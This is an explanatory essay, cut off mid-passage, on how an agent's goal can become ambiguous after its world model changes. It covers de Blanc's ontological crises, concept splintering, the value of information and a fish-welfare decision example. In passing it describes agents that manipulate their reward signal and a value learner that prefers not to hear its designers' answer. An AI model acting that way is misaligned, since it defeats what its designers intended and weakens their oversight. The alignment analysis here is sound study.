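# Whether gathering evidence can settle which interpretation of an agent's values is correct

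## How a new world model leaves a goal open to several readings

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, such as a doctor or a computer program. Most of the theory assumes that the agent knows its goal and is uncertain only about the world. For example, a farmer knows she wants a good harvest but does not know whether it will rain. But an agent can also be unsure about the goal itself. It may learn that the world works differently from what it had supposed, and find that the words of a long-held goal now fit two quite different things. If its next decision is permanent, the case for waiting to learn more depends on how likely the agent is to learn something that bears on what the goal meant.

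An agent's world model, or ontology, is the set of things and properties it uses to predict and evaluate what happens. A cook's model of a frying pan has heat and browning in it, while a chemist's has molecules. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goals. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility of 4.3 means nothing on its own. Multiplying every number by the same positive constant and then adding another constant to each result gives a new function that expresses exactly the same preferences.

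Most learning leaves a goal unchanged. In an example from Abel and Ho, someone who wants to avoid injury while training for a marathon learns that regular stretching helps and starts to stretch, which changes only how they pursue the goal. A goal becomes open to several readings when the new model no longer contains the thing the goal was about, or contains two things where the old model had one.

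### Translating a utility function from old states to new ones

Peter de Blanc states the problem formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function does too. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its utility function assigns numbers to the states of the old model, O₀, but not to those of the new model, O₁, so the agent cannot plan until those states have numbers too.

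One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal only over what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same whatever it believes about physics. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

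His own proposal is to build a map, φ, that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. The agent then evaluates a new state s by translating it back and looking up the old utility, U(φ(s)), taking the average where φ gives probabilities.

How the goal carries over depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc proposes that a good map should let either model stand in for the other. He pairs φ with a second map from old states to new. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give an answer close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match after translation. De Blanc measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,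 a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a computer search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

He tried it on a corridor. The agent believes it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end wall, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the ends with the ends and leaves the new middle square hanging between two old ones:

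| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was "right end" | Utility if the goal was "second square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal de Blanc gave his agent, the result is to go to the right end, as expected. The last column shows the same map applied to a goal he did not try. Here the middle square gets half credit, though it is hard to think of anyone who would have wanted that. De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but this is true only at the ends of the corridor. The map is least precise for the middle square, which is new in the new model and by his own figures comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

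More than one map can fit for several reasons. The simplest is that the search found several local optima, meaning maps that no small adjustment improves. Maps can also tie exactly. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines a symmetry of a decision process as a transformation of the process into itself that leaves both its dynamics and its rewards unchanged. De Blanc's score depends on dynamics and sensor readings but not on rewards. Suppose two rooms look identical and are joined by one door, and an agent's only action is to walk through it. Its goal is to be in room A. A map that sends each room to itself and a map that swaps them get exactly the same score, but the first keeps room A as the goal and the second makes it room B. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels the states, so nothing in the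 method breaks the tie.

Even a unique best map between the old and new models could misread the goal. De Blanc mentions, as a bit of a stretch, that the agent in the longer corridor might stand one step short of the right end. This is less of a stretch if whoever set the goal meant "three steps from the left end", which is the same place as the right end in a corridor of four squares. The score counts heavily against this answer because the fourth square used to have a wall beside it and now does not. But the score measures only how well the models predict each other. Its calculation doesn't include the utility function or why someone chose it.

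A reading of a goal is a candidate way of carrying it from an old world model to a new one. The agent at the end of its corridor has at least two readings, and some agents start with none. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that a goal such as "John Smith is healthy" requires the agent to find something in its learned model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health, and that the agent may not find it.

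*Ontology identification*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this failure with an agent that wants to make diamonds. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When the agent finds evidence of nuclear physics, it concludes that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics for its benefit, and it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer.

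The sensible repair is to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. This works, but it raises a question that could not be expressed in the old model, which is whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, but it has the same six protons and forms the same chemical bonds. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning someone we should care a lot about. We could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide. If we redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities, we would make that moral judgement without noticing.

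### Concepts that come apart

Most of what people value is much harder to define than carbon. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer co-written by Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why everyday concepts so easily become open to several readings. According to the primer, nearly every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that happen to go together. While they do, any one of them works as a definition. Death used to mean that the heart had stopped, which was easy to check and coincided with everything else that mattered about being dead. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. By the old definition, heart transplant patients die during surgery, and a police officer would have to arrest their surgeons. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases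 like this, where the features no longer go together.

Happiness is a good candidate for the same treatment. Today a pleasant feeling, smiles, certain brain chemistry and a tendency to answer "yes" when asked usually occur together, but they can be separated. A person with paralysed facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a one-line program can print "I am happy". In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a toy version in which an artificial agent earns reward for pictures labelled "happy". In its training data, every happy picture shows a smiling person with the word "happy" written across it, and every sad picture shows an unsmiling face with the word "sad". Later the agent gains the ability to change the writing, so it can put "happy" on a miserable face. Its past rewards fit "smiling face" and "the word happy" equally well.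 Most people would pick the smiling face as the better reading, but a smile isn't happiness either.

Not every new world model leaves a goal open to several readings. A car in a new colour is still a car, and Armstrong thinks the old concept of inertial mass had only one serious successor after relativity. The old concept of temperature had two serious successors: the physicist's quantity, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold.

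According to the same interview, Armstrong's team trained a classifier on images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, which were always either two zeros or two ones. A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a machine could use hundreds, since any curve of either digit is enough to tell the classes apart. Which features are worth separating depends on what other images turn up. If many show a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different split is useful. The new, unlabelled data produced the list of possible readings but gave no reason to prefer any of them.

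### Suffering, fish and a permanent choice

Suppose someone gives an agent the goal of reducing suffering. The agent learned what suffering is from mammals (people, dogs and laboratory mice). In every case it studied, damage signalling occurred together with a distress state. Damage signalling is the activity of nerves that detect harmful stimuli. The distress state spreads through the whole brain and outlasts the injury that caused it. The agent's old world model had a single property, suffering, that covered both. Then the agent learns more biology, and its new model has two properties that can occur separately, as they may in fish.

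Under reading 1, damage signalling counts as suffering. Under reading 2, only the distress state does. If d is 1 when damage signalling is present, s is 1 when the distress state is present, and each is 0 otherwise, then reading 1 scores an animal's condition as −d and reading 2 scores it as −s. In the mammals the agent learned from, d and s were always equal, so the two readings and every weighted mixture of them agree on all those cases. De Blanc's kind of map, which matches states by what happens next, is not much help. A fish with damage signalling and no distress state might flinch like a suffering mammal and a minute later behave like an unharmed one, so there are grounds for matching it to either.

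The agent is invented, but the biology is not far-fetched. Something like the split occurs even in mammals under the right drug. *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, a study of humans and mice, found that an unpleasant stimulus produces a fast broadcast across the brain and then a slower, persistent trace. Ketamine left the broadcast intact and blocked the trace. (The parallel is loose, since a signal that has already reached the whole brain is more than nerve endings firing.)

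Damage signalling, technically called nociception, is well established in fish. Researchers identified it in rainbow trout in 2002 and have since found it in several other species, according to *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*. The paper adds that nociception does not by itself amount to pain, but concludes that fish do feel pain.

People disagree about the second half. Fish have nothing like the layered cortex of mammals, and *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* identifies this as the central argument against conscious pain in fish. The same review cites a European Food Safety Authority panel that found evidence that some species have brain structures potentially capable of pain and fear. Another review, *Fish welfare in a changing world*, reports that views within its own team range from strong scepticism to full acceptance.

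The agent has to choose between two programmes for fish farms. The choice is permanent because either programme requires rebuilding the farms and breeding new stock to suit them. One programme targets tissue damage, with gentler handling, parasite control and drugs that block nerve signals. The other targets whatever triggers or prolongs the distress state, and allows injuries that do not trigger it. The stakes are large on any reading that counts fish. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* cites an estimate that 78 to 171 billion farmed fish were killed for food in 2019, compared with 81 billion farmed birds and mammals.

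The case for running a few more studies before making a permanent choice looks strong. A wrong choice would harm all the fish that come after it, whereas a delay would harm only those that live through it. Knowledge is also growing. An agent that had fixed its programme in 2001 would have done so before anyone had identified nociception in trout.

Suppose the agent studies injured trout until it has a complete account of what happens inside them. If the distress state is present wherever there is damage signalling, the two readings agree about trout, and the agent can go ahead without deciding between them. But if there is damage signalling without the distress state, the agent is no closer to a decision, because reading 1 still counts the trout as suffering and reading 2 still does not. Perhaps it should have studied the people who gave it the goal, or its own training, instead. Before delaying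 further, it needs to know whether anything it could observe, in a fish or anywhere else, would differ depending on which reading is correct.

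## When an observation is worth waiting for

Decision theorists measure the value of an observation by comparing two plans. In one, the agent chooses now, using its current beliefs. In the other, it makes the observation first and then chooses. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do with the second plan, before subtracting any losses from waiting.

In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell describes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, used in 1931. A photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. Suppose, for illustration, that the trip is worth 10 in fine weather and −6 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and fine weather and rain are equally likely. The trip is worth 2 on average, so the photographer should go. A perfect forecast on Saturday night would let the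 photographer go only when it will be fine, which is worth 5 on average, so the forecast is worth 3. But if a good pub by the station makes a wet trip worth 1, the photographer will go whatever the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing, even though it is just as accurate.

### Why free information does not hurt on average

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967, in response to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and everything else a bettor knows about the race. Both numbers are correct on the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, so the puzzle is why everyone prefers to bet using the second. Good answered that bettors who use more evidence can expect to do better. Others had proved similar results before him. Besides Hosiasson's paper,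 Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

The proof is short. Write U(a) for the utility of choosing option a. The agent does not know this number, because it depends on things the agent is unsure of, but it can work out the expected utility E[U(a)], the average over the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. If it chooses now, the best it can expect is

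maxₐ E[U(a)].

If it first observes a result e, it will choose whichever option then has the highest expected utility. Before it knows what e will be, it expects to get

E[maxₐ E[U(a) | e]].

Let a* be the option that looks best now. The agent can still choose a* after seeing any result e, so the best option at that point is at least as good as a*. The expected utilities of a* after each possible result average out to its expected utility now. The expected utility of choosing after the observation is therefore at least as large as that of choosing now. The two are equal only if one option would be best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

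The theorem assumes that the observation is free and that making it does not change anything the options depend on. Opening the oven to check a soufflé, for example, can make it collapse. The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalization and then maximise expected utility. Conditionalization means replacing its probability for each hypothesis with its probability for that hypothesis given the result. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, points out that the theorem does not cover an agent that thinks it might end up following some other decision rule. Russell also sets aside infinite cases and cases where the agent learns something without knowing what it has learned. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes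 may turn down free information, and the theorem does not cover them either.

The proof also applies when an agent is uncertain which reading of its goal is correct. Each hypothesis then has two parts, a reading of the goal and a description of what each option would bring about. If an observation is independent of the two parts taken together, no result changes the agent's probabilities. Every option keeps the same expected utility, so the same option stays best. The observation is therefore worth exactly zero, and nothing makes up for whatever the agent loses by waiting for it.

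### Three programmes and an imperfect signal

In the fish farm example, programme A targets tissue damage and programme B targets the distress state. Suppose there is also a compromise, programme C, which does a moderate amount about both. All three are permanent. The agent gives each reading probability one half, and it measures each programme against leaving the farms as they are:

| Programme | Worth under reading 1 | Worth under reading 2 | Average |
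|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If it has to choose now, the agent should choose C. If it could find out for certain which reading was correct, it would choose the matching programme and get 10. Certainty is therefore worth 4. If waiting loses 1 because of the fish that live through the delay, the agent still has a net gain of 3.

Most evidence is imperfect. Suppose waiting brings a signal that points to one reading or the other and is right with probability q, whichever reading is correct. Since the readings started out equally likely, the agent now assigns probability q to the one the signal points to. The matching programme is then worth 10q, and C is still worth 6, so the signal is worth max(10q, 6) − 6.

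| q | Best choice after the signal | Value of the signal | Value minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 0 | −1 |
| 0.6 | C or the matching programme | 0 | −1 |
| 0.65 | Matching programme | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | Matching programme | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Matching programme | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Matching programme | 4 | 3 |

In the second row, the signal is right 60% of the time. It is evidence by any ordinary standard, and an agent that ignored it would have the wrong probabilities. But the agent would do no better by acting on the signal than by choosing C without looking. Evidence is valuable here only if it could lead the agent to a better choice, so this signal is worthless even though it bears on the question. When the signal's accuracy is between 60% and 70%, it has some value, but not enough to justify the wait.

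Studies that are worth nothing alone can be worth something together. Two studies with q = 0.6 and independent errors agree 52% of the time. When they do, the agent's probability for the reading they both support rises to about 0.69, so the pair is worth 0.48. A third study adds nothing, because a two-to-one split leaves the agent's probability at 0.6, the same as after one study. It takes six such studies to be worth more than 1, assuming the agent can run all six during the same delay. Even six may not be enough if the studies share a flaw.

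The value of waiting for an observation depends as much on the compromise, C, as on the signal. Without C, the agent would be choosing between two programmes worth 5 each, and any signal better than a coin toss would be worth something. If C were worth 9 under both readings, even certainty would add only 1, which is what the agent loses by waiting. So the agent might do well to look for a programme that is good under both readings before it tries to find out which is correct. A strong initial opinion also reduces the value of waiting. If the agent already gives reading 1 a probability of 0.9, programme A is worth 9 now, and certainty would again add only 1.

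So far q has been given, but to work it out the agent needs to know how likely each result would be if reading 1 were correct, and how likely if reading 2 were. Even a complete account of an injured trout has q = 0.5, because the account would be the same whichever reading were correct.

The numbers in the table also depend on a choice of scale, since doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it expresses unchanged. If we double the numbers for reading 1, programme A is worth 20 under that reading and C is worth 12. The averages become 10 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C, so an agent that has learned nothing now chooses A instead of C. The calculation makes sense only if there is some fact about how much a unit under one reading is worth in units of the other. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, argues that such comparisons are only sometimes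 possible. The running example assumes that the two readings can be compared in this way.

### Learning what the programmes would do

Harris distinguishes learning facts about the world from learning facts about value. The agent could have a good reason to wait for facts about the world even if it has no hope of learning facts about value.

Suppose the agent can't get any signal about the reading, but is also unsure how well programme C would work. The 6 in the table was an average. If the new breeding stock tolerates C's mixture of treatments, C is worth 10 under both readings, and if not, it is worth only 2. The agent thinks these equally likely, and a trial on a few tanks would settle it. If C turns out well, the agent will choose C and get 10. If C turns out badly, the agent will fall back on A or B, which are worth 5 on average. Running the trial first is therefore worth 7.5, compared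 with 6 for choosing now. That gain of 1.5 is more than the 1 lost by delaying, so the agent should wait, even though the trial will leave its probability for each reading at exactly one half.

The two kinds of learning are easy to confuse in practice. An agent that says it is waiting "until we understand fish suffering better" could be waiting to learn what its programmes do to fish, or which reading of suffering is correct. A large research budget could go entirely on the first question while everyone involved believes they are making progress on the second. The research may still be worth its cost. It may even make the second question unimportant, if damage signalling and the distress state turn out always to occur together in farmed fish. But if the agent was waiting only to learn which reading is correct, facts about tanks and breeding stock do not settle that question.

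The loss from waiting can also depend on which reading is correct. Fish that have damage signalling but no distress state lose something during a delay if reading 1 is correct, and nothing if reading 2 is. A loss of 2 under reading 1 and 0 under reading 2 averages to the 1 we have been using.

### The uncertainty that facts would leave

Research on artificial intelligence has produced a general way to represent uncertainty about a goal. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey proposed agents called value learners, which start with a pool of candidate utility functions and learn which of them to maximise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary of the relevant part, describes an agent that assigns a probability to each possible world and, for each world, a probability that each set of values is the correct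 one. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected value across all these possibilities.

Here w is a possible world, meaning a complete description of the facts, including facts about the people who set the goal and about the agent's own training. P(U | w) is the probability that U is the correct utility function if w is the actual world. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the rule in full. An agent with evidence e should choose the action a that maximises

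Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_U P(U | w) · U(w).

The inner sum scores a world by averaging the candidate utility functions, each weighted by how likely it is to be correct in that world. The outer sum averages those scores over the worlds the action might lead to.

It is easy to get this wrong in a way that makes learning look bad, as Armstrong shows with an example from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time it will learn that cake is right and bake one, worth 1, and half the time it will learn that death is right and cause three, worth 3. The average is 2, so asking is worth 0.5,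 which is consistent with Good's theorem.

But suppose the designer writes P(U | e, a) in place of P(U | w), so that the agent uses its current 50-50 uncertainty to score what it will do after hearing the answer. If it learns that cake is right, the cake it bakes scores only 0.5. If it learns that death is right, the three deaths score 1.5. Asking therefore has an expected score of 1, while not asking scores 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

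A subtler fault arises if the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". A sensible agent would then favour cake without asking. In Armstrong's example, the agent keeps the probability at fifty-fifty unless someone tells it the answer, so it prefers not to hear. In effect, its designer has made the answer cause cake to be right, rather than provide evidence that it is. Armstrong rules this out by requiring that no action can change the probability the agent expects to give to any utility function, even when we suppose some further fact to be true.

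The reason for the clause about further facts also applies to worthless observations. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is the easy one before it acts. It can ask whether the right thing is the easy thing. By itself, the answer gives no information about whether cake or death is right, or about which is easy. But once the agent finds out which is easy, it can use the answer to work out which is right, so it can expect 2 if it asks and only 1.5 if it doesn't. An observation is therefore shown to be worthless only if it is independent of the combination of reading and outcome, not just of each separately.

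With P(U | w) in place, we can divide the agent's uncertainty about its goal into a part that facts would remove and a part that they would not. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which we can count in bits. An agent that gives each of two readings probability one half has one bit of uncertainty, and an agent that is sure of one reading has none. Information theory supplies the identity

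H(U) = I(U; W) + H(U | W).

H(U) is the agent's present uncertainty about which utility function is correct. The mutual information, I(U; W), is how much learning the whole truth about the world would reduce that uncertainty on average. The residual uncertainty, H(U | W), is the average uncertainty that would remain.

Suppose the only facts relevant to the fish agent's goal are facts about what its makers had in mind, and they were equally likely to have been thinking mostly of injuries or mostly of misery. Reading 1 has probability 0.8 if they were thinking mostly of injuries, and reading 2 has probability 0.8 if it was misery. The agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about which reading is correct. Learning all the relevant facts would remove only about 0.28 bits, leaving about 0.72.

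For the decision, learning all the facts would act as a signal with q = 0.8, which is worth 2, half of the 4 that knowing the correct reading for certain would be worth. With these probabilities, no study of the makers can be worth more than 2 as evidence about the reading, however long the agent waits. Entropy measures how much doubt there is, but not how much removing it would improve the decision. A signal with q = 0.6 removes about 0.03 bits of entropy and is worth nothing. Entropy is still a useful test at the extreme, because if I(U; W) is zero, the agent can't learn anything from any observation about which reading is correct.

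Armstrong notes that P(U | w) can stay between 0 and 1 even after the agent has collected all the morally relevant information. Whether it does depends on what P(U | w) is. The agent can't learn this by observing facts about w, because P(U | w) is the rule that turns those facts into evidence about U. Dewey therefore requires that someone give a value-learning agent an idea of what counts as evidence about the utility function. Armstrong similarly defines a moral fact as any fact that the agent's programmers have made relevant to its morality.

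Two agents could therefore study the same makers forever, agree about every fact, and still end with different amounts of uncertainty. An agent whose rule treats the makers' thoughts as decisive ends with zero bits, while one that treats them as 80% reliable ends with 0.72 bits. Neither will find an observation that proves the other's rule wrong, because each interprets observations by its own rule. Making an agent uncertain about the rule doesn't help, because it would then need a probability for each rule in each world. Averaging the rules with those probabilities would give a single P(U | w) again, which someone would still have to supply.

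Residual uncertainty is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the question is open. It describes the agent's probabilities, and a badly chosen rule could make it zero when the question is open, or large when the answer is obvious. How the agent should act on its residual uncertainty is a separate problem.

### Permanence alone is no reason to wait

Economists arrived at Good's inequality while studying land development. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, asked how to assess a development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose value was still unknown. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced the unknown future benefit with its average and compared totals. This omits the value of keeping the area so that people can decide its fate later, when they may know more. Arrow and Fisher called this omitted value quasi-option value.

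The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, considers a forest that could become farmland. Suppose people leave the forest standing for now. Keeping it will be worth 320 in total if it proves to hold very valuable genetic information, and 60 if the information proves much less valuable. Clearing it later will be worth 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, people who will find out which is true can expect 230, because they will keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. People who will never find out can expect at most 190, the average for keeping it. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value of leaving the forest alone for now.

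In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) writes this difference as an expected maximum minus a maximum expectation, the same expression as in Good's proof. For the fish agent, quasi-option value is the max(10q, 6) − 6 we calculated earlier, because each programme is permanent and only waiting keeps all three available.

An agent facing a permanent choice should not always wait, even though quasi-option value is never negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct a critic who had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. With q = 0.65, the fish agent has a quasi-option value of 0.5 but should still go ahead with C, because the delay loses 1 unit of value. Arrow and Fisher had already said that an irreversible action may be worth taking. The possibility of learning means that such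 an action needs a larger expected benefit to be justified.

Whether to wait also depends on what the agent could gain by acting later without learning anything. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls this the simple option value. For the fish agent, adopting C now is worth 6 compared with never doing anything, and waiting to adopt C without learning anything is worth 5, so the simple option value is 5. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the value of acting exceeds the simple option value plus the quasi-option value, which here is the value of the signal. Since 6 must exceed 5 plus the value of the signal, the signal has to be worth more than 1 to justify waiting, as before. An agent that left out the simple option value would compare 6 with a signal worth at most 4, and would never wait.

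These results are simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Michael Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of them need modifying when a developer can choose any level of development in between. For the fish agent, partial action might also be a way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann discuss oil off the coast of California, where finding out whether there is enough oil to sell requires drilling exploratory wells. If information comes only from acting, the prospect of learning is a reason to take some action. The agent might rebuild one farm, though again it would learn how the programme works and not how to interpret its own goal.

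Waiting can also have permanent consequences. The OECD chapter uses climate policy as an example. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover if the cuts prove unnecessary, but the warming that occurs while governments wait is also hard to undo. Likewise, the agent can't undo what the fish suffer during its delay, so that suffering counts against waiting. The chapter also reports one of the few attempts to estimate a quasi-option value, for tropical forest in Costa Rica. Including that value justified conserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right.

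If nothing will be learned, quasi-option value is zero, because the expected maximum equals the maximum expectation. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if waiting teaches the decision maker nothing about future returns, and the OECD chapter makes the same point about ignorance that cannot be resolved. Even when a choice is permanent and the agent seriously doubts which interpretation is correct, delay is justified only if the agent might learn something that could lead it to a better choice.

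### Readings missing from the list

All of these calculations start from a complete list of readings. The fish agent has two, and it divides its probability between them. But the history of concepts that turned out to cover several distinct things gives little reason to trust such lists. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 21* asked why we should expect the pool of utility functions in Dewey's proposal to include an adequate one.

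Suppose someone points out a third reading to the agent, on which an animal suffers to the extent that it would give up food or expend effort to make its condition stop. The agent had never assigned this reading a probability, so it has nothing to conditionalize on. Economists and philosophers call this change growing awareness. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* that, when it happens, the possibilities the agent already had in mind should keep their relative probabilities. If the agent gives the new reading 0.2, the two old ones each drop from 0.5 to 0.4.

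In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not require this in general, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. The fish example fits their objection. The agent may have found reading 2 plausible only because mammals in a distress state usually try hard to escape it. Once there is a separate reading based on escape, reading 2 should lose more plausibility than reading 1.

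Both views concern what to believe after the new reading has turned up, but an agent deciding whether to wait needs to know beforehand what such a discovery would be worth. It could add a line to its table for "some reading I have not thought of" and give it a probability. However, it cannot fill in the values of programmes A, B and C on that line, and without them it cannot calculate a maximum or an expectation.

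The method can undervalue waiting because new data can add to the list of interpretations, as the unlabelled images did in Stuart Armstrong's work with handwritten digits. An agent that waits might find an interpretation it prefers to any on its list, but it would not have assigned a value to that possibility when it decided whether waiting was worthwhile.

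## Doubts about facts, doubts about concepts, and doubts with no answer

An agent can be unsure how to interpret its goal for four reasons. It may be missing a fact about the world, or a fact about itself, such as what its makers had in mind. It may have every fact it needs but not have finished thinking about them. Or there may be no correct answer. Waiting for an observation can settle the interpretation only in the first two cases, so the agent should try to work out which reason applies before it waits.

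### Four sources of doubt

In the fish farm example, whether injured trout have the distress state is a factual question. Researchers could look for a slow, persistent trace in a trout's brain after an injury, as they did in humans and mice.

Facts about the agent include its history, its dispositions and the intentions of the people who made it. The agent might find an old email in which its makers described the goal as helping "anything that minds being hurt". The email would make reading 2 more likely, even though it isn't about trout. Doubt is empirical if facts of either sort would remove it. But the agent has to look for the two sorts in different places, because studying trout won't reveal what its makers intended.

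Conceptual doubt would remain even if the agent knew all these facts, but correct reasoning would remove it. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers gives the example of whether the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. The answer is the same however the world is, but nobody has worked it out. The fish agent could be in a similar position. Suppose it knows that its makers firmly believed a patient under a general anaesthetic does not suffer during surgery, and it also knows that nerves go on signalling damage while the surgeon cuts. It may have known both things for years without putting them together. When it does, it gains an argument against reading 1 without observing anything new. The formulas for the value of information do not cover this kind of progress, because they assume an agent that has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its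 knowledge.

A question is indeterminate if no fact and no reasoning gives it one correct answer. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field describes a case from Robert Brandom. A group of English speakers loses contact with everyone else before anyone has developed complex numbers, and later develops them independently. We write the two square roots of −1 as i and −i, and they write them as / and \\. Swapping i and −i throughout any mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true, so nothing about how the group does mathematics could favour one translation over the other. Field concludes that there is no hidden fact about which of their symbols means i. The two identical rooms that de Blanc's method could not tell apart produced a similar tie, but whoever set that goal may have had a particular room in mind, and then that fact about the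 agent's makers would break the tie.

Some philosophers doubt that any question is indeterminate. Field sets out an argument for this view, which he associates with Timothy Williamson. We can apply it to trout. Either the trout is suffering or it isn't, and whichever is true is a fact, so there is a fact about whether it is suffering. Williamson accepts this reasoning for vague words such as "rich". He thinks there is a fact about whether a moderately wealthy person is rich, even if nobody could find out what it is.

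Field finds that unbelievable. He accepts that the trout is either suffering or not, but he rejects the steps in the middle, because "it is a determinate fact that the trout is suffering" is a stronger claim than "the trout is suffering". He admits that he cannot define "determinate" in simpler terms, so he describes how someone who thinks a question may be indeterminate would distribute belief. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 that the trout is determinately suffering, 0.3 that it is determinately not suffering, and 0.5 that there is no fact of the matter. On Field's account, this person believes to degree 0.2 that the trout is suffering and to degree 0.3 that it isn't. These degrees add up to only 0.5, and the shortfall from 1 measures how far the person treats the question as indeterminate. For someone who is simply ignorant of a fact, the two degrees of belief add up to 1.

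An agent deciding whether to wait doesn't have to settle this dispute, because an answer that nobody can ever discover is no more useful to it than no answer.

The agent's residual uncertainty, which facts would not remove, can come from unfinished reasoning or from indeterminacy. We cannot tell which from the 0.72 bits we calculated earlier. The agent should keep thinking if its doubt is conceptual, but no amount of thinking would resolve doubt about an indeterminate question.

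Whether damage signalling counts as suffering when there is no distress state is harder to place than whether trout have the distress state. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, gives whether fish feel pain as an example of an empirical question, and whether their suffering is as bad as human suffering as an example of a normative one, meaning a question about what is good or right. The agent's question is neither of these. It concerns what suffering is, not how bad it is. Until the agent has an answer, "do fish feel pain?" isn't purely empirical either, since two biologists could agree about everything in a fish's nervous system and still answer it differently. (W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between questions of fact and questions about concepts, but a rough one is enough to separate the cases below.)

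### Water, jade and mass

People often keep using a word after discovering that the world is not as they had thought. Philosophers of language have argued for decades about what such words meant before the discovery.

In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Hilary Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours except for the liquid in its lakes and rain. People there call it "water" and cannot tell it from ours in ordinary conditions, but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. He supposes that in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew this chemistry, a man on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth had exactly the same thoughts and feelings. He argues that the first man's word "water" already referred to H₂O and the second man's to XYZ.

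His reason is that a person who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends to name whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The person need not know what makes two samples the same liquid, because that is for science to discover. If someone had brought a flask of XYZ to London in 1750, people there would have mistakenly called it water.

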